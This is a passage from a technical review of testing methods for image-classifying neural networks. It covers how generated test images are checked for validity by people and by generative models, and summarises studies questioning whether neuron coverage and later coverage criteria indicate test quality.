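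Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal values of a generative model, which then produces a new image. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing and moves its control points, and it cannot handle ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each of the two digit tasks, and each except DeepJanus produced 20 for ImageNet. The intended label was always "5" for the digit tasks and "pizza" for ImageNet. Two people judged each image, out of 220 who took part, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed about validity.

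The first number in each cell is the share of images that people considered valid. The second is the share of those valid images that still had the intended label.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
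| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than unrecognisable images. On house numbers, the two judges agreed on 74 of Sinvad's images. They considered 67 of these valid, but only about 6 of the 67 still showed a 5. The tool would have reported all 74 as errors, although people could confirm only about 6. Many of the others were convincing pictures of a different digit, which the classifier may well have labelled correctly.

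The generators may not be the main cause of some of these lost labels. DLFuzz makes only slight changes, yet half of its valid house numbers lost their label. House-number photographs are small and blurry and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people may misread the originals too. Without ratings of the unaltered photographs, the size of this effect is unknown. The judges disagreed about the validity of 24 to 32% of each generator's house numbers, and leaving out these doubtful images probably makes the generators look better. None of the five tools adds fog or rain, so the percentages don't apply to weather effects.

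### Rejecting images with a generative model

Having people check thousands of images is expensive, so several groups use a generative model as the validator instead, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. After training on the classifier's training images, it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validator rejects an image if its reconstruction is too poor.

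The tester has to decide what "too poor" means. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) takes a second dataset that clearly doesn't belong to the task, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and chooses the threshold that best separates the two datasets. SelfOracle, a validator first built for driving systems, needs no second dataset. It fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training images, and the tester picks the share of ordinary images that SelfOracle may wrongly reject.

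Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with their human judges. The validators accepted 84% of all images and agreed with the judges on 78%, which they describe as a good match. But the judges accepted about 88% of the images, averaged over generators and tasks, so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often.

The validators did especially badly on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. People considered 75 of 93 images valid. Dola and colleagues' validator rejected 65 of these and SelfOracle rejected 60, while both accepted all 18 invalid images. Riccio and Tonella attribute the wrong rejections to the background, which is completely black in the original digits but often not in DeepXplore's versions. People ignore a slightly grey background, but it differs from the images the VAE was trained on. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including 4 of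 Sinvad's that people could not recognise as any real object. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it can reconstruct almost anything.

### How invalid images affect coverage

Dola and colleagues tested eight digit and house-number classifiers with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which combines running a network with solving equations about its neurons. Their validator rejected 42% of the generated images on average and every image from DeepConcolic. No people checked these results. Riccio and Tonella's judges considered all of DLFuzz's handwritten digits valid, while the same type of validator rejected 59 of 99. The 42% is therefore better read as the share of images unlike the training data than as the share that people can't recognise.

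Coverage didn't distinguish accepted images from rejected ones. On three of the four house-number networks, DeepXplore's accepted and rejected images had the same neuron coverage. In one example with the 52-neuron digit classifier LeNet-1, 100 accepted DeepXplore images activated 36 neurons, 100 rejected ones activated 35, and the two sets together activated 42, so a tester who aims for high coverage would keep the rejected images. This doesn't show that rejected images raise coverage more than others, because another 100 accepted images might also have activated new neurons.

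Across all networks and tools and four coverage criteria, the rejected images covered at least as much as the accepted ones in 72% of comparisons. A third of all the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no accepted images, so its rejected images automatically covered at least as much. Without DeepConcolic, the share is just under 60%.

Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective to steer the search towards images that resemble the training data. The modified search found 5.6 times as many valid tests on handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. However, they used the same VAE to guide the search and to judge the results, so part of the gain may be images that suit this particular VAE.

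### Does the filter remove the corner cases?

These validators reject images that are improbable given the training data, which is how Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case. If the training images contain no fog, the tester is looking for images such as a foggy stop sign, but the validator is designed to reject them. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) also objects that such validators only flag outliers and do not consider the whole distribution.

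In Riccio and Tonella's study, DeepJanus turned coloured house numbers into black-and-white drawings. SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 images on which the human judges agreed, although the judges recognised 46 of those 75 as house numbers.

Dola and colleagues suggest a design that answers part of the objection. A filter would check each image before the classifier and return an error message for unfamiliar ones. Testers would test the classifier only on images that the filter accepts, and test the filter on a much wider range. If the filter rejects a foggy sign, the classifier never has to label it, and the car can slow down or hand over to the driver. This is reasonable where stopping is safe and fog is rare. If a car has to drive in fog, rejecting every foggy sign is also a failure, so testers still have to collect valid foggy signs to test the filter.

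How many images a tester discards also depends heavily on the generative model used to check them. For one digit classifier, the VAE rejected under 1% of DLFuzz's images, whereas PixelCNN++ rejected all of them.

### Letting human performance set the limit

A different approach limits the strength of a transformation to what people can still recognise, however rare the resulting image is. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measured this limit for eight transformations, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. About 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

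The same setting can ruin one photograph and barely affect another. Brightening a dark picture may even help. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visible change in the image instead of the setting:

visible change = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's information survives in the transformed image. It is 1 for a perfect copy and close to 0 for a ruined one. The visible change is 1 minus VIF, or 0 if the transformation is invisible or improves the picture. Hu and colleagues sorted the image pairs by visible change and found where people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. For frost on ImageNet photographs, this happened at 0.84, and up to that limit they require a classifier to be as accurate on frosted images as on clear ones. A second limit, 0.91 for frost, is where people's answers stop agreeing with those given for the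 originals. Testers can use it to check whether a classifier is consistent on unlabelled photographs.

None of the 13 classifiers tested met these requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfall was small on ImageNet, where noise reduced ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars from 99.53% to 99.08%. It was larger on 32 × 32 pixel photographs, where changes in contrast reduced one classifier's accuracy from 99.36% to 91.33%. ImageNet-C's five fixed severities don't match the human limits. Its brightness changes go beyond what people tolerated, while its noise, defocus blur and frost don't reach the limit.

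These limits hold only for the task and kind of image used to measure them. The limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on the small photographs. Recognising a car is easier than telling a 50 from an 80, so the car limit for blur would allow too much blur on speed-limit signs. Because the limit describes average performance, some images within it may still be unreadable. Hu and colleagues also draw strengths evenly from the allowed range, and acknowledge that this may not suit every application, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

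### Checks published in 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) still uses a fixed limit on pixel changes, accepting altered images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels. For pixel values up to 255, this means a root-mean-square change below 25.5. Brightening a whole picture by 30 exceeds this limit, although it rarely hides anything. Changing every pixel of a 14 × 14 sign by 160 in a 100 × 100 picture may erase the sign, but the altered image is accepted because its ratio is about 21 decibels.

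In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) describe a practical need for better validation at a company that detects defects in power-grid equipment. The company had used a diffusion model to add fog, rain and snow to 847 photographs from South Korea, each at three strengths. Two trained labellers checked the images for distortion and missing parts, and company experts then checked that cracked insulators were still cracked and intact ones still intact. Removing the images on which the labellers disagreed left 6,493 pairs of original and altered images, of which only 54.2% were valid. In some of the invalid ones, snow hid so much that even experts couldn't have found a defect. The study's definition of validity also excludes unnatural lighting, which makes it stricter than Riccio and Tonella's, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable.

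Their tool computes 13 measures of similarity for each pair, including VIF and a VAE's reconstruction error. A small classifier uses them to predict whether the pair is valid. It passes low-confidence pairs to a person and learns from the answers. With 19.5% of the power-grid pairs checked this way, 96% of all verdicts were correct. The experiment simulated the person with the known answers, so every checked pair counts as correct, and the error rate on the other 80.5% was about 5%. On a public set of small photographs, reaching 96% accuracy required checking almost half the pairs.

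Another approach is to avoid generating invalid images in the first place. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) restricts how far a generator may move from typical images. Two assessors accepted 44% of the handwritten-digit tests generated without the restriction and 80% of those generated at the best setting. The 44% is 11 of 25 images, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. Too strong a restriction makes the images all alike, which again loses rare cases. *XMutant* (2025), a paper on another test generator, uses SelfOracle and human judges to check validity. For digits, an image is valid if a judge names any digit, and it has kept its label if that digit is the intended one.

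### Reporting failures so that the count means something

The number of failures depends on how large a deviation the tester counts as a failure. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) found that most images violated its rules at a very strict tolerance and that the share dropped quickly as the tolerance grew, much as DeepTest's error count did. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) grades deviations as minor, small, moderate or large and counts only moderate and large ones as violations. Domain experts should set the limits. For outputs such as angles and positions, a report should give the number of failures at several tolerances.

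A test report on a classifier should give the number of images tested and the number failed for each transformation and strength. People should then label a random sample of the failures without knowing the seed image's label or the network's prediction. Suppose a classifier fails on 400 of 1,000 signs at a visibility of 100 m, and people confirm 70 of 100 sampled failures. Then about 280 of the 400 failures are real, with a plausible range of roughly 240 to 310. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) confirmed 62% of 967 reported violations in a similar check on language models. Faulty transformations of the input were the most common cause of false alarms.

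The tester should also check a sample of the images that passed. If 120 of the 400 failures and 30 of the 600 passes are unreadable, 850 valid images remain and the error rate is 280/850, or 33%. Removing unreadable images only from the failures would give 280/880, or 32%, and the gap widens when more of the passes are unreadable. Checking the passes also uncovers errors that were counted as passes, such as a 6 that has been rotated into a 9 but that the classifier still labels 6.

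Finally, a search that keeps altering one failing image can produce hundreds of near-copies. The tester can group failures by seed and transformation and report the lowest strength at which each seed fails. Failures from different seeds may still share a cause, such as a classifier that misreads every red sign in fog. Pixel distance is a poor guide to shared causes, so grouping failures by features that a network extracts is more promising. Riccio and Tonella cite an experiment by Attaoui and colleagues in which people looked for the common cause of a group of failures. People did no worse with groups of five images than with groups of ten to fifteen, so a developer needs to look at only a few images from each group.

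## Does higher neuron coverage mean a better test set?

Coverage-guided testing depends on the assumption that higher coverage makes a test set better. The assumption combines three claims, and critics have tested all of them since 2019:

- Coverage tracks failures. Of two equally large test sets, the one with the higher coverage makes the network fail more often.
- Seeking coverage helps. A search that tries to raise coverage finds more failures than the same search without that goal.
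- High coverage indicates a robust network.

Each claim needs its own experiment. Testing whether coverage tracks failures requires comparing many test sets of the same size on one network. Suppose a classifier fails on 5% of images of signs in fog. A set of 1,000 such images then contains about 50 failures and a set of 100 contains about 5. The larger set will normally have higher coverage too, so coverage and failures would rise together because both grow with the number of images. Testing the claim about searching requires running the same search with and without the coverage goal, and testing the claim about robustness requires comparing networks.

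Even if higher coverage went with more failures in ordinary test sets, a search that maximises coverage might find inputs that activate more neurons without causing any errors.

### One test set, a hundred networks

Li, Ma and colleagues raised the first doubts in a four-page paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Coverage criteria divide the possible states of a network into regions, such as sections of each neuron's output range. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that Li and colleagues found adversarial examples spread throughout these regions. If almost every region contains some images that the network gets wrong, reaching a new region doesn't show that the tester is closer to finding a failure. A region also counts as covered once a single image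 reaches it, even if the network gets that image right and would get a similar one wrong.

Dong and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment on the link between coverage and robustness. They trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on handwritten digits and 11 on small colour photographs. They attacked each with three methods for making adversarial examples and retrained it separately on the examples from each method, producing 75 more networks. For all 100 networks, they measured the coverage of the dataset's ordinary test images and compared it with two estimates of robustness.

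One estimate, the CLEVER score, is roughly how far an image's pixels can move before the network's answer could change. The other, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much a change in the input can grow in the network. For a fully connected layer, it is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights of any neuron. If one neuron has weights 4 and 1 and another has 0 and −2, the sums are 5 and 2, so the constant is 5. Changing each input by at most 0.1 then changes each output by at most 0.5. In a simple network, the constants of all layers are multiplied together, and a robust network should have a low product.

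To compare the rankings, Dong and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of networks:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The correlation (τ) between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. A τ of −0.29 means that, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Among the other criteria, only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and it did so weakly and only on the colour photographs.

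These results contradict the claim that high coverage indicates a robust network. They provide little evidence about whether a test set with higher coverage finds more failures, because the test images for each dataset stayed the same and only the networks changed. Coverage also depends heavily on architecture, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between types of network. Dong and colleagues found that one family, GoogLeNet, often showed correlations opposite to those of the others. Both robustness estimates concern small changes to pixels, and a network that resists those can still fail on foggy images.

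Coverage is also slow to compute. Dong and colleagues used 4,150 GPU hours to compute their 25 measures, and the coverage criteria took the longest.

### Attacks that also try to raise coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the test sets instead. They started from sets of 100 correctly labelled images, balanced across the classes, and altered them with two adversarial attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the pixels step by step in the direction that increases the network's loss, without letting any pixel move further than a fixed limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change that causes an error. To both attacks they added a term that rewards coverage. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the program makes this sum as small as possible:

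attack loss + size of the change + λ · Σ unevenness of each layer

The unevenness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a layer's activations and a perfectly even distribution. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose a layer of four neurons outputs 1.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. At a threshold of 0.25, two neurons are active. Now suppose the program spreads the same total more evenly, as 0.40, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Scaling within the layer turns these into 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so three neurons are active. The weight λ sets the importance of evenness relative to causing an error.

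The method did raise coverage, though modestly. At a threshold of 0.2, the average gain over the eight networks (six classifiers and two steering networks) was 17% of the original coverage. As λ rose, the attacks caused fewer errors:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

That is a drop from 65 errors to 35 in a set of 100 images. The table is direct evidence on whether seeking coverage helps, because Harel-Canada and colleagues controlled the weight on coverage themselves.

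They produced 2,095 test sets in total and calculated how coverage correlates with three properties. The first is the share of images that cause an error. The second, naturalness, estimates how much the altered images still look like ordinary pictures. The third, evenness, is the entropy of the network's answers divided by the logarithm of the number of classes. It is 1 if all classes are equally frequent among the answers and 0 if the network always gives the same answer.

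Failures and evenness each have 64 settings, which combine two attacks, eight networks and four coverage thresholds. Naturalness also has 64, with the same attacks and thresholds but two measures and only four networks, because the measures don't suit handwritten digits. Harel-Canada and colleagues required a strong positive correlation, of at least 0.7, to count a result as support for coverage.

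| Property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation, of any strength |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that cause an error | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of the answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The individual results for failures are less one-sided than this table suggests. Only one correlation was strongly negative, at −0.83. It was for the classifier DenseNet121 at a threshold of 0, where the method never raised coverage by more than 0.06% of its original value, which is too little to matter in practice. On another classifier, ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were positive and moderately large, between 0.52 and 0.59. Both strong positive correlations came from one digit classifier under the Carlini-Wagner attack, at neighbouring thresholds. Under PGD, the same classifier had weak negative correlations at those thresholds. The sets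 also differed in the attack's own settings, such as how far PGD could change a pixel, which affects the attack's success whether or not coverage matters. Together, the correlations show that coverage is an unreliable guide to failures, but not that it is consistently harmful.

A further experiment on handwritten digits shows how a search can exploit the coverage score. Harel-Canada and colleagues first measured the coverage of 100 images of each digit at ten thresholds. The digit 8 ranked highest on average, and 6 and 1 ranked lowest. They then took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, to 34%, and the classifier now labelled 45% of the images "8". Since only a tenth of the images were 8s, at least 105 of the 300 were other digits that the classifier mistook for an 8. The set contains plenty of failures, but a large share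 of them are the same mistake. The 45% is enough to show the skew, but the reported evenness score of 0.26 can't be right by their own definition, since a set with 45% of its answers in one class scores at least 0.30.

This counts against the best argument for the coverage term in DeepXplore. Pei and colleagues accepted a drop in the number of disagreements because they expected the rest to be more varied. Here, searching for coverage made the network's answers less varied.

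Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined images from the public versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest. Coverage had no strong positive correlation with any of the three properties for DeepXplore's images. For DeepTest's images, the only strong positive correlation was with evenness, at a threshold of 0.5. Many of the tools' driving scenes had turned completely white but kept the original image's steering angle as their label. A white image contains no information about where to steer, so a wrong prediction on it isn't evidence of a fault in the network.

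### Selecting images because they raise coverage

Yan, Tao and colleagues also studied coverage and robustness in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, presented at the same conference in November 2020. For each of eight classifiers of digits, house numbers and small photographs, they generated many adversarial examples and added the 250 that raised coverage most to the training set. They repeated this until they had made ten additions, then trained a version of the network on each of the eleven training sets, including the original. If neuron coverage worked like code coverage, each version should have been more robust than the one before.

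Robustness went up and down as coverage rose. A single dip is enough to rule out a steady rise, but the correlations were weak too. Yan and colleagues compared 12 versions of the coverage criteria with 11 measures related to robustness, and all 132 correlations lay between −0.4 and 0.4. If each correlation is based on the eleven training sets of a single network, values of this size could easily arise by chance.

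Two of the thresholds could not show a rise at all. At 0.1 and 0.3, the original training images already covered every neuron.

Yan and colleagues also compared DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer, with the PGD attack. Coverage could guide a search to failures, but images that caused errors didn't necessarily raise coverage. DeepHunter's images differed more visibly from their seeds. Yan and colleagues treat this as a flaw, comparing such images to program inputs that break the program's stated conditions. That objection is reasonable for adversarial examples but not for synthetic corner cases, since a sign in light fog is still a valid input.

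Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated most of this work, but not the part on how the criteria correlate with one another. They added a larger network, a simpler gradient attack and a set of higher-resolution satellite photographs.

| Result | Outcome in the replication |
|---|---|
| Robustness doesn't rise steadily with coverage | held |
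| Gradient attacks cause more errors than DeepHunter | held (p < 0.001) |
| Training against gradient attacks doesn't protect a network from DeepHunter's images | held (p = 0.024) |
| Images that raise coverage are no better for retraining than images that don't | new result; no significant difference on any of 11 measures (p from 0.079 to 0.487) |

The new result comes from an experiment that tests coverage better than comparing DeepHunter with a gradient attack does. The attack follows the network's gradient towards an error while DeepHunter applies random transformations, so the attack might do better however useful coverage is. For the last row, Yang and colleagues took misclassified images from the same fuzzer and separated those that activated new neurons from those that didn't. Both groups came from the same transformations, so they were meant to differ only in coverage.

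The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the groups are equal, and two of the p-values were below 0.1. The experiment also measures how useful the images are for retraining rather than how well they find failures. But if activating a new neuron meant an image had exposed a new kind of fault, training on such images should have helped more.

The replication is only partly independent. Yang and colleagues used the same fuzzer, DeepHunter, so any flaw in it would affect both studies. They also followed the original settings and consulted the original study's first author about details.

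Coverage did no better in one study outside classification. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed To Make Person Detection More Robust* (2022) describes repeated rounds of finding errors in a person detector and retraining it, with coverage either included in the definition of an error or left out. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the experiment produced no evidence that coverage helps make the detector more robust.

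### A search for coverage alone

Most of the critics' experiments try to raise coverage and cause errors at the same time. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, also ran a search aimed only at raising coverage. They measure coverage by how evenly a neuron's outputs are spread over its range. This resembles k-multisection coverage but doesn't require dividing the range into sections. The table shows the accuracy of normally trained classifiers on images altered in different ways.

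| Alteration | House numbers | Clothing | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 93% | 82% |
| Random noise | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| Search for coverage only | 92% | 91% | 81% |
| PGD attack | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| PGD attack that also seeks coverage | 90% | 88% | 79% |

Searching for coverage alone lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points, and random noise lowered it more on clothing and small photographs. Adding the coverage goal to PGD made a very effective attack almost harmless. On house numbers, the classifier's accuracy was 24% under the plain attack and 90% under the combined one. Piat and colleagues gave coverage a weight of 100 in the combined attack, so a lower weight would probably have weakened the attack less. That weight doesn't affect the row for coverage alone, which is strong evidence that activating neurons more evenly is a poor way to find errors through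 small pixel changes.

Piat and colleagues also included coverage in training, and their result is the most favourable one for the claim about robustness. Networks trained to use their neurons more evenly were more accurate under PGD attacks than normally trained ones, at 47% instead of 24% on house numbers and 28% instead of 13% on small photographs. Training directly on PGD's adversarial examples worked far better, at 88% and 71%, and adding the coverage goal to those attacks lowered these figures to 65% and 34%. Using neurons more evenly seems to help somewhat during training, but it isn't a substitute for training on the changes that the network has to withstand.

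### Why coverage and failures can diverge

Neuron coverage does not depend on whether the network's answers are right, so it can rise when there are no errors and stay the same when there is one. It can also rise because the images have become less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues compare two of their test sets, one with 29% coverage and the other with 33%. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far the altered images are from the originals, was 0.10 for the first set and 2.96 for the second. A tester who went by coverage would choose the second set. The distance is calculated using a network trained on ordinary photographs, not judged by people, but in this example the second set's images are also visibly noisier.

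When an optimiser may change an image only so much, it also has to trade one goal against another. Suppose that brightening a pixel by 0.1 lowers the network's score for the right answer by 0.3 but also lowers an inactive neuron's output by 0.5. To cause an error, the program should brighten the pixel, and to activate the neuron, it should darken it. With a weight λ on coverage, the benefit of brightening is

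0.3 − 0.5 · λ.

Once λ exceeds 0.6, this is negative, so the program darkens the pixel and makes the right answer more secure. The two goals don't conflict where they favour the same change. The drop from 65% to 35% in Harel-Canada and colleagues' attacks shows that raising coverage and causing errors are different aims, although coverage-guided testing tends to treat them as one. It doesn't show that coverage is an unusually bad goal to add, because any additional goal could lead to such conflicts.

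Full coverage can also leave most combinations of neurons untested. If each neuron is either on or off, n neurons have 2ⁿ possible patterns, so ten neurons have 1,024. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture with both a vehicle and a stop sign activates both neurons, which gives full coverage of the pair without testing a stop sign on an empty road.

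This example assumes that each neuron detects only one thing, which makes coverage look more informative than it is. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite network visualisation research that found single neurons that respond to cats, foxes and cars. If a picture of a cat activates such a neuron, the neuron counts as covered, although the tester has learned nothing about how it responds to cars.

Neurons also differ in how much they affect a network's answer. Jin and colleagues added slight noise to images and measured how much each neuron contributed to the resulting change in the network's loss, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the members of a team. In a test with 500 pairs of digits, images that the network got wrong tended to activate more of the high-contribution neurons than the unaltered images did. This is not very surprising, since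 they had selected these neurons for their effect on the loss. But it still illustrates a weakness of neuron coverage, which counts a neuron that can change the answer the same as one that hardly affects it.

### How far the defence of coverage holds

The most important objection to the critics of neuron coverage is that they mainly tested adversarial perturbations. Dong et al. and Piat et al. did so, as did Harel-Canada et al. in their main experiment. Fog, blur and darkness change many pixels together in a regular way, and they may activate neurons differently from adversarial noise. A tester would want to find a neuron that stays inactive on every clear image but responds to haze.

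Some of the evidence does address this objection. Yang and colleagues found no advantage in retraining on coverage-raising images from DeepHunter, which changes brightness and contrast and applies blur and rotation. Harel-Canada and colleagues also found no strong correlation between coverage and failures for images from DeepXplore and DeepTest, which come from transformations too. In DeepXplore's own experiment with changes in lighting, adding the coverage term led to 10 to 14% fewer disagreements between networks. These results make the objection much weaker for simple transformations, but not for realistic fog and rain, because none of these experiments compares coverage-guided and unguided selection on such images.

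DeepHunter also finds failures that gradient attacks miss. Training networks against those attacks did not protect them from DeepHunter's images, and Yang and colleagues found this even when they restricted the fuzzer to changing pixel values. It is unclear whether DeepHunter needs coverage to find these failures, because neither Yan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared it with an unguided fuzzer.

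Defenders can also argue that a missing correlation doesn't make coverage useless. Harel-Canada and colleagues agree, and warn only against using coverage as the sole goal when generating tests. They recommend searching for failures, naturalness and evenness together. But experiments also count against coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues changed the weight on coverage and counted the errors, Piat and colleagues ran attacks with and without it, and in both cases the attack that sought coverage found fewer errors. Both tested attacks that make small changes to pixels, so for such attacks defenders can no longer answer that the evidence is only a missing correlation.

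The remaining defense of neuron coverage is that programmers still use code coverage, which has drawn the same criticism. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014), a study of conventional software, and see their own findings as a parallel. Yan and colleagues, however, write that many studies have confirmed the link between code coverage and software quality. The two papers agree about neuron coverage but disagree about code coverage, the measure it imitates.

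Code coverage is useful mainly because it shows programmers which code to test next, even if it is a poor predictor of how many faults the tests will find. Neuron coverage has the same weakness, and it doesn't show testers what to try next. The coverage report identifies inactive neurons but not what kind of picture would activate them, if any can.

In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues still list the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) examine whether criteria based on neurons, their values and decision paths can guide the search for failures in *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* disputes the evidence for one of the newer criteria.

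A direct test for weather images would be fairly simple. A researcher could generate several thousand foggy and rainy images, have people remove the invalid ones, and draw many sets of 100 from the rest, choosing half of the sets at random and half by coverage. Measuring coverage would be worth the effort only if the sets chosen by coverage exposed more distinct faults than the random ones.

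## Do later coverage criteria measure test quality better?

Neuron coverage and most of DeepGauge's refinements measure whether individual neurons reach certain values. Later criteria are meant to measure things more relevant to testers, such as how unfamiliar an image is to the network or which neurons determined its answer. Guo and colleagues link a slight drop in publications in 2021 to growing doubts about the existing criteria, and the recovery from 2022 to attempts to address those doubts.

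### Surprise coverage

Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced surprise coverage in 2019. A program records the neurons' outputs for every training image. A test image's surprise is the distance between its outputs and the recorded ones. The tester chooses an upper limit for surprise and divides the range below it into equal buckets. Coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test image. The idea, as Guo and colleagues explain it, is that a good test set ranges from images much like the training data to very different ones.

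Suppose the limit is 2 and the range below it is divided into four buckets, each 0.5 wide. A clear stop sign has a surprise of 0.1, a copy in light fog 0.4 and a copy in dense fog 1.3. The first two fall into the same bucket, so the three pictures cover two of the four buckets, or 50%. A completely white picture with a surprise of 5.2 is above the limit and doesn't count toward coverage. If the tester raises the limit to 6 to include it, the four pictures cover three of twelve buckets, and coverage drops to 25%.

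There is better evidence for surprise coverage than for neuron coverage. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Yan and others that compared test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage correlated with the number of errors, while the criteria that use neuron outputs directly did not. But surprise coverage responded little to the number of classes in the test set, whereas neuron coverage did reflect it. Wang and colleagues obtained similar results and also found that surprise coverage was the better indicator of natural errors, meaning unaltered images that the network misclassifies.

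Yuan, Pang and Wang, who proposed a rival criterion in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object that surprise coverage rewards unfamiliar images whether or not they reveal errors. They added adversarial noise to 1,000 small photographs without changing any of the network's answers. These pictures exposed no new errors, but they reached 463 new buckets under one version of surprise coverage, while the full test set of 10,000 photographs reached 146. Weather images probably carry the same risk, since a picture in which fog hides the sign completely may be more surprising than one in light fog, although only the second is a valid test.

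Surprise can also be slow to compute. The version that Yuan and colleagues used for this comparison checks each test image against all the training images. With about a million ImageNet training images, it took over 12 hours for a single test set, while faster criteria took minutes.

### Neuron Path Coverage

*NPC* proposes a criterion that considers only the neurons that contribute most to the network's answer. It finds them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's score for the chosen label among the neurons of the previous layer and repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. The shares in each layer add up to the original score. If the score for "stop" is 6, a layer of three neurons might have shares of 4, 2.5 and −0.5, where the negative share is evidence against "stop". The neurons with the largest shares in each layer form the image's critical decision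 path.

The program extracts a path for every training image, groups the paths within each class and merges each group into one typical path. It then compares each test image with the typical path of its group. One variant of the criterion compares which neurons are on the path, and the other how strongly those neurons respond. Both variants sort the differences into buckets, much as surprise coverage does.

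When the researchers blanked out the outputs along the paths, the network's predictions changed in 98.9% of cases on average. This supports the claim that these neurons matter for the answer, but a test set that covers many different paths could still miss faults. A second experiment, more relevant to testers, found that among test sets of equal size, coverage by the first variant rose with the number of natural errors. Coverage by the second variant correlated with how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes.

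The method needs access to the network's weights and gradients, and it works only for networks that make predictions, not for those that generate images. For these reasons, Yuan and colleagues left it out of their experiments, so their results don't show how it compares with the criterion they proposed.

### Input distribution coverage

All the criteria so far depend on the neurons of the network under test. Input distribution coverage, published by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa in 2023, uses only the images. It compresses each test image into a short list of numbers with a variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of generative model the same researchers had used to reject invalid images. Ideally, each number represents a feature such as the slant of a digit. The method divides the range of each number into intervals and records which combinations of intervals occur in the test set.

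When three numbers are each divided into four intervals, each pair of numbers has 16 combinations of intervals, which makes 48 across the three pairs. One image covers one combination per pair, or 3 of the 48, so full coverage takes at least 16 images. Unlike a list of inactive neurons, a missing combination, such as thick strokes with a strong slant, also suggests what image to make next.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, report that this criterion correlates strongly with fault detection. For corner cases, however, it has the same weakness as VAE validators, because the program filters out test images that don't resemble the training images. If the training images contain no fog, a test set can reach full coverage without any foggy images.

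### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues call their own criterion NeuraL Coverage, or NLC. They derived it from eight requirements. Four of them concern what a criterion should measure:

- the continuous output of a neuron, without dividing it into "active" and "inactive",
- how neurons vary together,
- how the outputs of a layer are distributed,
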